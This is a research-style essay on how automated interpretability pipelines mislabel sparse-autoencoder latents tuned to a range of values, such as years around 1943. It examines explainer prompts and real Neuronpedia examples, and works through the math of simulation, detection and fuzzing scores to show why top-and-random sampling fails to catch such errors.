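Sampling by quantile helps less if people write more about the war years, because each quantile holds the same number of passages, however few years they cover. If each war year had three times as many passages as any other year, the war years would supply more than half of the examples. Dividing the activations into equal intervals of strength would represent the sides of the curve better.

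The problem is harder when the explainer sees the examples without their activation values. It then has 20 passages with years scattered between 1931 and 1955, and no evidence that 1943 activates the latent more strongly than 1933. A latent equally active in all 25 years would produce a similar list. The explainer might reasonably write "the 1930s to the 1950s", which gets the range about right but omits the peak, or it might name an era such as "mid-century history".

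The *SAEBench* procedure puts the same brackets around every token above 1% of the latent's maximum, so the brackets don't show that "1955", with an activation of 0.14, is weaker than "1943". If the explainer were given strengths on a scale from 0 to 10, it would see 10 beside 1943, 5 beside 1950 and 1 beside 1955, and could work out where the activation peaks and how quickly it fades.

Even then, every example comes from a passage on which the latent is active, so the explainer has to infer where the activity stops. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in GPT-2 XL with the automated label "years, specifically four-digit years". The neuron was active on 1959 in one test sentence and inactive on 2003 in another. The label correctly identified years as the variable but omitted the limits of the range.

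Paulo and colleagues tested whether including activation values in the prompt improves labels, and found a gain of only about one percentage point. But their main tests measured only whether a label could be used to tell if a passage was active or if the right tokens were marked. A label that placed the peak at 1943 would have scored no higher than one that gave the correct range, so the result doesn't show how much the values would help with a bump-tuned latent.

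## How a range of values gets named as a topic

An explainer that sees examples from the whole tuning curve still has to follow its prompt, and the widely used prompts specify a short phrase that names what the examples have in common. For the invented 1943 latent, "World War II" fits that instruction better than a description of a curve would.

### What the prompts ask for

In 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 label neurons in GPT-2 XL from the five passages that activated each neuron most. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, OpenAI focused on short explanations but warned that some neurons may be "impossible to describe succinctly", because they could have many unrelated meanings or meanings that people have no words for. A bump-tuned latent is easier to describe, because "years near 1943, fading to nothing by about 1930 and 1956" takes only 11 words.

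The prompt in Paulo and colleagues' pipeline asks the explainer what the examples have in common, and tells it that it needn't mention uninformative examples and shouldn't list several possible interpretations. These instructions are sensible for a latent that detects misspellings, but they work against the invented latent. An explainer that interprets the latent as being about the war can dismiss as uninformative the few passages that mention 1942 but not the war. If "World War II" and "years near 1943" both seem plausible, the explainer has to choose one.

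The same prompt has an optional version in which the explainer reasons in steps before it answers. Its worked example uses idioms such as "over the moon". According to the sample reasoning, activations are highest for the more common idioms, but the sample label is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment", which omits how the activation varies. An explainer that copies this example will learn to notice differences in strength but leave them out of its label.

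Neuronpedia moved towards even shorter labels in 2025. Its *np_token-act-pair-logits*, a May revision of OpenAI's prompt, instructs the explainer to be more concise and to drop openings such as "phrases related to". A month later, Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, introduced a method that goes further, with examples of padding to avoid in the prompt and some trimming of the answer afterwards. For one latent, it replaced a 23-word label with the single word "sounds". Lin considers the old label needlessly detailed and partly inaccurate. That may be right, but a label of that length could specify a variable, a peak and a width. Lin also concedes the method may do worse on subtle patterns in longer texts, though no example had turned up by then.

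A later prompt, Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general*, gives the explainer fewer instructions. One of its stored labels mistakenly contains the explainer's working, which restates those instructions: 3 to 20 words, a single word, phrase or pattern, no lists of tokens, and nothing like "words related to". If the restatement is accurate, the 11-word position label would be acceptable. The request for a pattern is then a bigger obstacle than the length limit, since the restated rules don't require the explainer to report how the activation changes from one example to the next.

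### Activation strengths in the prompt

Suppose the corpus contains the sentence "The mill opened in 1936, burned down in 1943 and reopened in 1953." The invented latent's activations on the three years are 0.51, 1.00 and 0.25, or about 5, 10 and 2 on a scale from 0 to 10. This sentence gives three points on the tuning curve and doesn't mention the war. The format of the prompt determines how much of this information the explainer receives.

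OpenAI's original prompt lists every token with its activation, one pair per line. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) objected in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* that this format takes four times as many tokens as the text alone and is hard to read. They tried four simpler formats that present the passage as normal text. These formats put brackets around the most active tokens, list them afterwards, or do both. Only one of the four includes activation values.

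A prompt in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows ten passages on which a latent is active and ten on which it is not, with the same markers around every token whose activation is above zero. The inactive passages could show where the range ends, but few of them are likely to name a year such as 1960. The prompt also includes the warning "you should NOT restrict your understanding to just those marked tokens" and directs the explainer to the words before them. This helps when a latent stays active after a date has been mentioned, but when the latent is active on the year itself, it directs the explainer to nearby mentions of things like tanks and treaties.

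For the mill sentence, the formats compare as follows:

| Prompt | What the explainer sees |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, original version | Every token with its activation, including the zeros |
| Lee and colleagues, summary version | The plain sentence, then a list of its most active tokens |
| Paulo and colleagues | The three years in markers, then the values 5, 10 and 2 |
| *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* | The three years in identical markers |
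| Neuronpedia, *np_acts-logits-general* | The sentence, with 1943 named as its most active token |

Lee and colleagues' results supported using the simpler formats. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the summary version cut the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. It also raised the average score from 0.17 to 0.21, where the score measures how well another model can predict a neuron's activations from the label. With GPT-4 as the explainer, the formats did not differ significantly. Adding activation values to the version with both brackets and a list made little difference, and Lee and colleagues concluded that the values were, if anything, slightly harmful.

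As with excerpt length, averages over many neurons are weak evidence about the few that may track a continuous variable. A format without activation values can do well on average and still remove the only evidence of where a bump peaks. Lee and colleagues also tested their prompts on 19 puzzles, artificial activation patterns with a known answer. A puzzle based on the invented latent would directly test whether an explainer uses activation values when they matter.

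### Why a short noun phrase is not enough

A phrase such as "World War II" or "misspelled words" names a class, and a passage either belongs to it or doesn't. A tuning curve gives an activation for every value of a variable. Describing even a plain bell curve requires specifying the variable, the centre and the width.

The label "years near 1943" gives the variable and the centre but not the width. The invented latent has a standard deviation of 6 years, so its activation for 1950 is 0.51. With a standard deviation of 2 years, the activation would be exp(−49/8), or about 0.002, which the cut-off sets to zero. The label would fairly describe either latent. "The 1940s" gives a start and an end, but it doesn't distinguish 1940 from 1943, and it excludes 1950.

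The error also depends on which periods have familiar names. The years around 1943 are known for World War II, but the years around 1955 have no single event of that size, so an explainer would be more likely to call a latent centred there "the 1950s". That label names the right variable, time, even though the latent's range would run from 1943 to 1967. Two latents with curves of the same shape could therefore get different labels, one a topic and the other a decade.

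Some researchers label a neuron with a weighted sum of concepts instead of a phrase, such as a large amount of "dog" plus a smaller amount of "pet". A scorer can then calculate an expected activation from the sum. This format can express a graded response, but it treats the concepts as separate items. Describing the invented latent this way would take a term for each of its 25 years, while a formula in one variable needs only a centre, a width and a cut-off.

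### Four different errors

"Mislabelled" can mean several things for a bump-tuned latent. The invented latent makes it possible to separate four errors, because its activation on any year is known:

| Error | Example of a label | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong variable | "World War II" | Fits an undated battle account, on which the latent is silent, and excludes a 1950 farm report, on which it is half active |
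| Wrong extent | "the 1940s" | Leaves out 15 of the 25 years on which the latent is active |
| Sharp boundary | "years from 1931 to 1955" | Treats 1955, with an activation of 0.14, like 1943, with 1.00 |
| Missing neighbours | "years near 1943, fading to nothing by about 1930 and 1956" | Describes this latent correctly but omits the others that are active on the same years |

Naming the wrong variable is the most serious of these errors because it leads to false predictions in both directions. Someone who switched off a latent labelled "World War II" to see what information the model has about the war would also change how it processes a 1950 farm report, and might never think to check for that effect.

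An error of extent is often harmless in comparison. If every year is equally common, the ten years from 1940 to 1949 account for about 60% of the invented latent's total activation. The label "the 1940s" would be good enough for someone who only wants to find latents that respond to 1943, but it would mislead someone who wants to know whether the latent affects text about 1936. A sharp boundary matters mostly when activation strength matters, for example when a monitoring tool raises an alarm if the activation exceeds some threshold.

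A label can also mislead by leaving out neighbouring latents, even if every word of it is true. For example, the latent that peaks at 1955 is more active on 1950 than the 1943 latent is. A reader who sees only the 1943 latent's label could conclude that switching off that latent removes the model's information about 1950, when most of that information may lie elsewhere.

A single label can combine several errors. If a scorer treats "World War II" as "any passage that names a year from 1939 to 1945", the variable is right, but the range is too narrow and its boundaries are too sharp.

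### A latent that promotes 1942, 1943 and 1944

Latent 9626 in GPT-2 small, which is listed on Neuronpedia, may be a real counterpart to the invented one. It comes from an autoencoder with 24,576 latents, trained on the residual stream (the activation vector that each layer reads and adds to) at layer 4. On Neuronpedia, GPT-3.5 Turbo labeled it "specific dates related to historical events", and GPT-4o mini labeled it "specific years and notable events during World War II".

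Both explainers used *oai_token-act-pair*, Neuronpedia's version of OpenAI's original prompt. It includes activation values, yet neither label contains a number. If the latent is bump-tuned and centred near 1943, the first label names the right kind of variable but covers far too wide a range, since it includes 1789 as well as 1943. The second is closer in time but mixes years with events, so it is partly a position label and partly a topic label.

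The latent looks like a position on a timeline because of the tokens it promotes most. The top four are 1942 (1.05), 1943 (1.02), 1944 (1.01) and 1941 (0.95). The tokens 1938, 1945, "Allied", 1939 and 1946 have lower values, between 0.78 and 0.80. The years 1938 and 1946 fall outside World War II.

The list of promoted tokens estimates which next words the latent makes more likely, whereas a tuning curve shows which inputs make the latent active. The list comes from comparing the latent's decoder direction with the direction for each word in the output vocabulary. This calculation uses only the model's weights, not any passages, and ignores what the eight remaining layers do to the signal.

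The list also looks too rough to read as a curve. The top ten includes 1938 and 1939 but not 1940. "Reincarn", presumably a piece of "reincarnation", ranks above 1938 with a value of 0.82. If a seemingly unrelated fragment can score that high, the order of the tokens around 0.8 probably means little.

Either kind of latent could produce such a list. One that tracks the year would plausibly promote nearby years, because a text that mentions 1942 often goes on to mention 1943. One that detects the war could promote the same years, because they are likely next words in an account of it, and it would better explain "Allied". The years 1938 and 1946 are slightly better evidence for a latent that tracks the year, but they also belong to the war's run-up and aftermath.

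Activations would be far more informative, but the stored page has none and displays "No Known Activations." It lists the latent's density as 0.025%. If that was measured on the 3.1 million tokens listed for the page, the latent was active on about 800 of them. Plotting those activations against the years in the passages would be a good start, but only an experiment that separates the year from the war could show which one the latent responds to. Without either, the case is only suggestive.

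Promoted tokens can be even less informative than this. Neuronpedia labels latent 71597 in a layer-17 autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B "references to specific years or events in a historical context", which again leaves open whether the latent responds to dates or to events. The promoted tokens include "Year" and "201", the first token of a year in the 2010s, but fragments such as "alking" and "ets" have the same value of 0.06. This page has no activations either.

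Newer prompts show the explainer the tokens that a latent promotes. Lin's method does so because these tokens often indicate what the latent is about. Given a list that begins with 1942, 1943, 1944 and 1941, an explainer would probably name the early 1940s instead of the war. This might correct the variable named in the label, but it can also produce a label that describes the latent's output instead of its input. In one of Lin's examples, the old method described a mixture of locations, political words and code, and the new one produced the label "cities" because the promoted tokens were all cities. That label could describe the latent's effect on the output very well and still be a poor guide to which passages activate it.

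### A latent for the words "World War II"

A topic label is accurate for some latents. Latent 20162 in the layer-5 autoencoder for GPT-2 small has the label "references to World War II", and its strongest activations on Neuronpedia, from about 38 to 51, are on the token "II" in "World War II". The passages cover radar, debt, a military parade and the siege of Leningrad, so the explainer had varied examples with one obvious thing in common.

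The weaker activations show that the latent does not track the year. One passage gives the date 21 June 1942, but its most active token is still "II". The only year among the listed tokens, 2001, has an activation of just 5.6 and comes from a sentence about the 11 September attacks. The latent also promotes words such as "Memorial", "Veterans" and "Bomber" instead of years.

Even here, the label "References to World War II" leaves out some of what the latent responds to. The latent's activation is 21 to 28 on "III" in "World War III", about twice the 12 to 14 on "WWII", although the label would lead a reader to expect the reverse. Activation is also higher on "I" in "World War I", at 15 to 23. The latent seems to respond partly to the wording, mainly to "World War" followed by a numeral. The label therefore fits the strongest activations well and the rest more loosely.

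### Cold weather and extreme heat

Goodfire, whose researchers plotted the year latents in Llama 3.1 8B, describes two latents at opposite ends of the temperature line in its post *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* They are labeled "Cold weather and its effects" and "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments". Goodfire compares such labels to the proverb about blind men who each touch a different part of an elephant, because each label may be locally accurate but leave out the overall structure.

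This is the clearest published example of missing neighbours. A reader could not tell from either label that the two latents belong to the same scale, or that other latents cover the temperatures in between. A search of the labels for "temperature" would find neither latent.

It is harder to tell whether the labels contain other errors. Latents at the ends of a line may not be bump-tuned. A weighted sum changes steadily along a straight line, so a ReLU latent can start activating at some temperature and keep rising to the end of the range. "Extreme heat" is a fair name for that response and needs no upper limit.

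The words about "effects" are more doubtful. Bhalla and colleagues built the temperature line from fixed sentences that give only a temperature. If the two latents are active on those sentences, they can activate without any mention of effects on activities or environments. The explainer could easily have drawn that part of the label from the corpus, where people usually mention extreme heat because of what it does.

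### Topic latents that also carry a date

A latent linked to a date does not necessarily represent a position on a timeline, as the 2024 study of calendar words in GPT-2 shows. The researchers found the two axes along which the decoder directions of the year latents varied most. The years ran in order around an arc on these axes. The researchers then placed latents that were not directly about years on the same axes.

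Many of those latents also fell roughly into historical order. One for Saddam Hussein came before those for Barack Obama and Mitt Romney, followed by one for Donald Trump. A latent's angle around the arc corresponded to its period, and its distance from the centre corresponded to how specific it was about time. Latents for single years lay far out, those for groups of years in the middle, and those for people and events close to the centre.

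The order was imperfect, with "medieval" and "fascism" at about the same date and "knight" considerably earlier than both. The researchers suggested that this may reflect when books used these words most. They chose the displayed latents at random from those to which a person could assign a period, so the plot shows that some topic latents carry a date, but not how many do.

"Saddam Hussein" is presumably the right label for the first of these latents, even though its direction also contains information about time. The labels are based on the tokens that activate each latent most strongly, the same kind of evidence that can mislead an explainer about 1943. The risk is smaller here because a person's name is much more specific than a year. A latent whose strongest tokens are all parts of one name is unlikely to be active on every passage about 1991.

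This weakens the case that latent 9626 is a timeline latent. Its direction is clearly related to the early 1940s, but the direction of a latent that responds only to the war might be too. The two possibilities differ in what activates the latent, which can't be determined from its direction alone.

### How often explainers make this mistake

No published study appears to have measured how often explainers give a topic label to a latent that tracks a range of values. Bhalla and colleagues give their geometric account as one reason automated labelling is difficult, but they don't test any labels. Measuring how often this mislabelling happens would require tuning curves and labels for the same latents. Bhalla and colleagues have tuning curves for latents that track years, and Neuronpedia has labels for millions of latents, but nobody seems to have compared curves with labels for more than a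 handful of examples.

Kim and colleagues come closest to counting labelling failures in general. Three experts used the team's system to sort all 16,384 latents of an autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B into five categories. Each expert judged between 45% and 51% of the latents to be well explained. Most of the others had no coherent pattern. Between 243 and 731 latents had labels that missed a shared context, such as a topic or tone.

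None of the five categories is for positions on a scale, and a bump-tuned latent could fit several of them. An expert who thought "World War II" matched the examples well would call the latent well explained. One who noticed stray passages from the 1930s and 1950s might call it noisy. The incoherent splitting category, for pairs of latents that divide one concept at an arbitrary boundary, would fit the latents that peak at 1943 and 1955 quite well, but using it would mean treating a normal result of tiling as a defect.

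The totals are also less reliable than they look. Each expert assigned a final category by hand to only about 100 latents, and a classifier extended these judgements to the rest. On a reference set of 233 latents, the classifier's labels scored between 0.23 and 0.29 on a measure where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.60 to 0.65 for the experts' own labels. Kim and colleagues found that the classifier did worst on the rarest categories, because it had as few as two examples to learn from. It would probably have the same problem with a category for latents that track a continuous variable.

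## Simulation scores and the wrong label

Almost nobody compares labels with tuning curves, so a mislabelled latent is usually noticed only if its label gets a bad score. The oldest scoring method predicts an activation for every token, so in principle it could give a higher score to a label that describes a curve, but the result depends heavily on which passages the researchers choose. With the usual passages, "World War II" can get a nearly perfect score for the hypothetical 1943 latent.

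### A predicted activation for every token

OpenAI introduced simulation scoring in 2023, when it used GPT-4 to label neurons in GPT-2 XL. For each token in a passage, the scorer assigns a probability to every whole number from 0 to 10, and the probability-weighted average is its predicted activation. If it gives 5 a probability of 60% and 6 a probability of 40%, the prediction is 5.4.

The score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions and the true activations:

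r = Σ(a_i − ā)(p_i − p̄) / √[Σ(a_i − ā)² · Σ(p_i − p̄)²]

Here a_i is the true activation on token i, p_i is the prediction, and ā and p̄ are their averages. The sums run over the tokens of all passages together. A score of 1 means the predictions rise in a straight line with the activations, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. Multiplying every prediction by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, leaves r unchanged. A label therefore only needs to convey how the activations compare with one another, not their size.

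OpenAI's scoring set for each neuron contains the five passages with the strongest activations and five random passages. Atkinson and Feucht explain in their course notes on the method, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), that neurons activate too rarely for random text alone to give a representative sample. If a neuron doesn't activate in any of the ten passages, the correlation is undefined.

Cost is another reason to keep the sets small. In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that simulation with GPT-4o mini would cost $4,700 per million latents, compared with $125 for methods that use yes-or-no answers.

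### The 1943 latent on two sets of tokens

Suppose a scorer follows labels literally. Given the label "World War II", it predicts 1 on the years 1939 to 1945 and 0 on every other token. The first test set has 100 tokens. Five are the years 1941 to 1945, which appear in the latent's top passages, and the latent does not activate on the other 95.

The correlation r is easiest to calculate from averages. The covariance is the average of a·p minus ā·p̄, and r is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances of a and p.

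- The five activations (0.946, 0.986, 1, 0.986 and 0.946) add up to 4.86, so ā is 0.0486. Their variance over the 100 tokens is 0.0450.
- The scorer predicts 1 on the same five tokens, so p̄ is 0.05 and the variance is 0.0475.
- The covariance is 0.0486 − 0.05 × 0.0486 = 0.0462, which gives r = 0.0462 / √(0.0450 × 0.0475), or about 1.00.

The second set has one token for each of the 25 active years and 75 tokens with zero activation. The activations add up to 14.48, with a mean of 0.145 and a variance of 0.0850. The scorer marks only seven of the 25 years, and the activations on those seven add up to 6.55. The covariance is 0.0655 − 0.07 × 0.145 = 0.0553, the variance of the predictions is 0.0651, and the correlation r is 0.0553 / √(0.0850 × 0.0651) = 0.74.

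For "the 1940s", the scorer marks ten years whose activations add up to 8.74. The covariance is 0.0729, the variance of the predictions is 0.09, and r is 0.83. Other labels can go through the same steps:

| Label, and what the scorer predicts | 1941 to 1945 only | All 25 active years |
|---|---|---|
| "World War II": 1 for 1939 to 1945 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| "the 1940s": 1 for 1940 to 1949 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
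| "years": 1 for any year | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| "years from 1935 to 1951": 1 for those years | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Position label, read as a straight-line fade from 1943 to zero at 1930 and 1956 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Position label with the exact curve | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Every label gets a perfect score on the first set because the set contains no year for which their predictions differ much. The label "World War II" gives wrong predictions for 1935 and 1950, but the set includes neither year. In this set, nearly all the variation in activation is between the five years and the 95 tokens with no activation.

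A formula from Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, shows how little a label can lose by ignoring the curve. Chen derived it for a rule that always marks the middle token of a passage, but the algebra holds for any label that marks exactly the active tokens and treats them all alike:

r = √[(1 − π) / (1 − π + κ²)]

Here π is the share of tokens on which the latent is active, and κ is the standard deviation of the activations on those tokens divided by their mean. In the first set κ is 0.02, so r is almost 1. In the second κ is 0.51, which gives the 0.86 in the table for "years". When active tokens are very rare, as in ordinary text, the same κ gives 0.89. Even when the test set includes the whole curve, a label that ignores the curve's shape still scores high if it picks out the right tokens. "World War II" loses points mostly because it leaves out 18 active years.

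The straight-line reading matters because a short position label can't specify a bell curve. A bell curve isn't necessary, since the straight line scores 0.998 on the second set.

The order is reversed on the first set, where "World War II" scores 0.9997 and the straight-line position label 0.9991. The difference is trivial, but some methods use this score to choose between labels. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) searches for the description that maximises the correlation between simulated and true activations. A search like this that tested candidates only on passages from the peak would have no basis for preferring the position label and might reject it.

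So far the scorer has treated "World War II" as a set of years, which is generous to the label. A scorer that treats it as a topic would also predict activation on words such as "tanks" and "retreat", where the invented latent does not activate. If each of the five top passages contains one such word, the score on the first set falls from 1.00 to 0.69, and with two it falls to 0.55. Scoring token by token therefore gives some protection against labels that name the wrong variable.

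The protection is weaker for labels that mention both dates and the war. A scorer given the label "specific years and notable events during World War II", which GPT-4o mini gave a real GPT-2 latent, would probably predict activation on the year tokens. The protection is also weaker if a latent stays active for several sentences after a date, because it would then be active on the war words in those sentences too.

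### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

In the table, "years" scores higher than "the 1940s", although it also covers 1789 and 2003, because none of the 75 silent tokens is a year and the scorer never makes a wrong prediction about one. The latent is silent on exactly 75 of the years from 1900 to 1999. If those years replace the silent tokens, "years" predicts 1 everywhere and has no correlation with the latent's activations, while the other labels' scores stay the same.

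In 2024, EleutherAI described this weakness as a bias toward recall, meaning that the method rewards a label for covering active tokens more than it penalises the label for covering silent ones. Huang and colleagues had already illustrated it with years. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". Half of what the label covers is wrong, but the score drops only if "2001" appears in at least one of the five random passages. If a fraction q of all passages contain "2001", the probability of this is 1 − (1 − q)⁵, or roughly 5q when q is small.

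The same argument applies to the battle account that never gives a year. If one passage in 1,000 is like this, a scoring set has about a 0.5% chance of including one among its random passages.

Huang and colleagues also ran fairer tests on the labels of 300 neurons that had simulation scores of at least 0.8. OpenAI interprets such a score as meaning that a label accounts for most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior". When GPT-3.5 wrote sentences that fit each label, the neurons were active on 64% of them. The labels fitted only 50% of the text on which the neurons were active. Within this group, labels with higher simulation scores did not do better on the new tests (the correlation was −0.1). A weak correlation is partly to be expected when every score lies between 0.8 and 1, but the error rates are still high for labels that scored so well.

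Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, turned the two kinds of error into sanity checks for scoring methods. They start with a unit, a concept that correctly describes it, and labels marking the inputs the concept applies to. In the *missing labels* test, they remove the labels from a random half of those inputs, which makes the concept too narrow. In the *extra labels* test, they add labels to random other inputs until twice as many are labeled, which makes the concept too broad. A usable metric should score the altered concept lower than the original in both tests.

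They ran the tests on real units in vision and language models and on idealised units that match a concept perfectly. A metric passed if the score fell noticeably for more than 90% of units in every test. Of 18 metrics, five passed: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve. The results for correlation depended on how the researchers chose the inputs:

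| Metric | Narrow concept detected (real units) | Broad concept detected (real units) |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation, all inputs | 99% | 100% |
| Pearson correlation, top and random inputs | 88% | 60% |
| Rank correlation, all inputs | 64% | 49% |

The problem with simulation scoring is therefore the choice of passages, not the formula. For an idealised unit active on one input in 1,000, doubling the concept's coverage lowers the ordinary correlation from 1 to about 0.71, but with top-and-random inputs the change is less than 0.001. Oikarinen and colleagues say this explains the poor results that Huang and colleagues found among high-scoring labels.

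Despite these numbers, top-and-random sets probably aren't good at catching labels that are too narrow for a bump-tuned latent, such as "World War II" read as a range of years. The missing labels test removes the concept at random, so about half of the strongest examples lose it and the score drops. The label "World War II" instead keeps every year near the peak and omits mainly the sides of the curve, which a top-and-random set hardly ever includes.

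Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests with real subclasses and superclasses of image categories instead of random ones, and got similar results. But the images a subclass leaves out aren't necessarily the ones that activate the unit weakly, so this check doesn't cover units with a tuning curve.

The random half of the set seldom helps. The earlier example has 200 active passages in a corpus of 10 million tokens, or about 39,000 passages. Of the 200, 160 name a year outside 1941 to 1945, so five random passages have about a 2% chance of including any of those 160.

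A researcher can oversample strong activations and then correct for it by giving those passages less weight. Oikarinen and colleagues say this correction would let the method pass the extra labels test. For a tuning curve, the sample must also include the weaker years, because weighting cannot restore years missing from the sample. *Beyond Top Activations*, a study of explanations for vision networks, reports a roughly 40-fold reduction in the cost of using crowdsourced ratings to measure correlation across the full range of activations.

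### How much of the score comes from telling passages apart

A top-and-random set offers another way to get a good score without describing the latent well. Half of the passages contain strong activations and half contain almost none, so a scorer gains something just by predicting higher values throughout the first kind. Chen separates this gain from the skill of picking the right tokens inside a passage:

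r = r_w · √(1 − η²) · √(1 − η̂²) + r_b · η · η̂

The first term is the within-passage part, where r_w is the correlation between the token activations and the predictions after subtracting each one's passage average. The second term is the between-passage part, where r_b is the correlation between the passages' average activations and average predictions. The weights depend on η², the share of variance in the true activations that lies between passages, and on η̂², the same share for the predictions.

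A rule that predicts one constant value for each passage can't capture variation within a passage, so its score can't exceed η. It reaches η if it predicts each passage's true average.

Chen applied this to 400 GPT-2 XL neurons from OpenAI's published data. The average η was 0.288, while GPT-4's simulations averaged 0.160. OpenAI's files list each neuron's five strongest passages first, so Chen also tried a rule that predicts 1 on every token of the first five passages and 0 on the rest. This rule uses neither the label nor the text, but it scored 0.227 and outscored GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons. Chen found comparable shortcuts in fuzzing, one of the yes-or-no methods.

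The result shows that a simulation can score 0.2 on this benchmark without any knowledge of which tokens activate the neuron, let alone by how much. It doesn't show that GPT-4 cheated, since GPT-4 had no access to the order of the passages and Chen thought of the rule after looking at the data.

The shortcut helps more when a latent stays active for longer. If the invented latent is active on one token in each of five 64-token passages and inactive in five others, η is only about 0.09. If it stayed active after the date for half of each top passage, η would be 0.58. A scorer could then do fairly well with the label "World War II" by marking every word of the war passages.

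The main difficulty with scoring a graded response is that the passages fall into two widely separated groups, one with high responses and one with zero. A scorer can do well just by telling these groups apart, and there are hardly any passages in between to test whether it correctly predicts a half-strength response to 1950.

Chen's decomposition doesn't isolate grading either. Most passages name only one year, so the difference between a 1943 passage and a 1950 passage affects both parts of the score. The 1950 passage has a lower average activation, and the activation on its year token is less far above that average. A high r_w would show that the scorer finds the right tokens, but the scorer could still be treating them all alike.

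Passages that name several years are more useful. The earlier sentence about a mill, which names 1936, 1943 and 1953, separates the labels better than five dispatches from the front. If each word and punctuation mark is a token, "World War II" scores 0.87 on this sentence and "years" scores 0.86, compared with 1.00 for the exact curve.

Chen's results for sparse autoencoders are more encouraging than those for neurons. For 49 latents in GPT-2 small, Chen cut ten 64-token windows from ordinary web text, five around active tokens and five at random. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of generating text. It reached an average correlation of 0.331, which fell to 0.013 when Chen shuffled the labels among the latents. The within-passage part accounted for 0.285 of the total. So a scorer can use the labels of these latents to find the active tokens, which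 it would have to do before it could grade them.

### Can a language model simulate a graded response?

The calculations for the invented latent assume that a scorer given a position label will predict about half strength for 1950. No published experiment seems to have tested this by giving a scorer such a label and comparing its predictions with a tuning curve. The nearest evidence comes from Chen, who varied how many levels Jev could choose from:

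| Levels available | Average score, 400 neurons | Average score, 49 latents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.48 |

If scorers were good at grading, ten levels should do clearly better than two. Ten levels helped slightly on the neurons and not at all on the latents, where the small drop from four levels to ten wasn't significant after Chen corrected for multiple comparisons. The passages for the latents were also made of short snippets joined together, which revealed where the strongest activations were.

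But this was a poor test of grading. It used existing automated labels, which were written to be short, so most of them probably gave no basis for grading. The ten-point scale also measured how well a token exemplifies the label, from an incidental connection to "the strongest possible instance of the description". That makes sense for misspellings, but it is less obvious which level 1950 should get under the label "years near 1943, fading to nothing by about 1930 and 1956".

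Rank correlation measures only whether the scorer puts tokens in the right order. On the 400 neurons, it was only 0.08 for GPT-4 and 0.07 for Jev. However, rank correlation failed both of Oikarinen and colleagues' checks, because it depends mostly on the order of the many inputs unrelated to the concept. These figures are therefore weak evidence about whether either model could rank 1943 above 1950.

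Even with a crude scorer, the position label should beat the 0.74 that "World War II" scores on the set with all 25 years. Suppose the scorer can predict only 0, 0.5 or 1 for the invented latent. If it rounds each true activation to the nearest of these, the position label scores 0.97. If it can't predict degrees of activation at all but turns the label into a sensible range, such as 1935 to 1951, the label still scores 0.93.

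When the text states the year, a short program can do the grading without a language model. It can find each four-digit year, calculate its distance from 1943 and apply the curve. A program would also be safer for the character-count latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku, because a language model receives text as tokens and would have to work out how many characters each one contains. A program that looks for digits wouldn't be enough for a latent that responds to dates the model infers, because it would predict zero for a passage about the Normandy landings that doesn't state the year.

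## Detection and fuzzing scores and the choice of negatives

Detection and fuzzing take less compute than simulation because the scorer outputs yes or no instead of predicting an activation for every token. Neither test can distinguish a bump from a flat range, since both treat weak and strong activations alike. They could still show that "World War II" is the wrong label for the invented 1943 latent, because that label also leads to wrong yes-or-no answers. Whether they do depends on the choice of passages, especially the negatives, where the latent doesn't activate.

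### Two yes-or-no tests

In detection, the scorer reads the label and a few passages, and decides for each passage whether the latent is active anywhere in it. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. EleutherAI described both tests in July 2024. Its detection test used 50 active passages, five from each tenth of the activation distribution, and 20 random inactive ones. Its fuzzing test used 70 active passages, with the active tokens marked in 50 of them and inactive tokens marked in the other 20.

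A scorer that always said yes would be right on 50 of the 70 passages in either test. EleutherAI therefore used balanced accuracy, which gives both groups equal weight:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of positives accepted + share of negatives rejected)

The first share is the label's recall. A scorer that guesses, or that accepts everything, gets 0.5 on average.

In detection, a weak activation counts as much as a strong one. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* formally defines a passage as positive if any token in it has an activation above zero. For the invented latent, a passage that names 1955, with an activation of 0.14, counts the same as one that names 1943.

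Paulo and colleagues defend this simplification by arguing that a latent is inactive on nearly all text, so a predictor with only two values, zero and the latent's average activation when active, could capture most of the variance. For the invented latent, such a predictor would account for about 79% of the variance in ordinary text. But the other 21% comes from the shape of the tuning curve, which is the only thing that distinguishes a latent that peaks at 1943 from one that responds equally to all 25 years.

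A label can score high on fuzzing and low on detection. One latent in Paulo and colleagues' data had a label about verbs that link a subject to additional information. The label scored 0.90 on fuzzing, where the marks pointed to verbs such as "is", and 0.43 on detection, where the scorer had to guess which of many passages with such verbs activated the latent.

### The 1943 latent under detection

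Suppose a scorer with the label "World War II" accepts every passage that names a year from 1939 to 1945 or describes the war, and rejects all others. Suppose also that passages naming other years don't mention the war.

If the positives all come from 1941 to 1945 and the negatives are random undated passages on other subjects, the scorer makes no mistakes and the label gets 1.00. If the positives are spread evenly over 1931 to 1955, the scorer accepts those from seven of the 25 years, so recall is 0.28 and the score is ½ × (0.28 + 1) = 0.64.

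Assuming an even spread makes the test look better than it is, because people write more about the war years. If each year from 1939 to 1945 has five times as many passages as any other year, those seven years supply 35 of every 53 positives. Recall rises to 0.66 and the score to 0.83, although the label and the latent have not changed.

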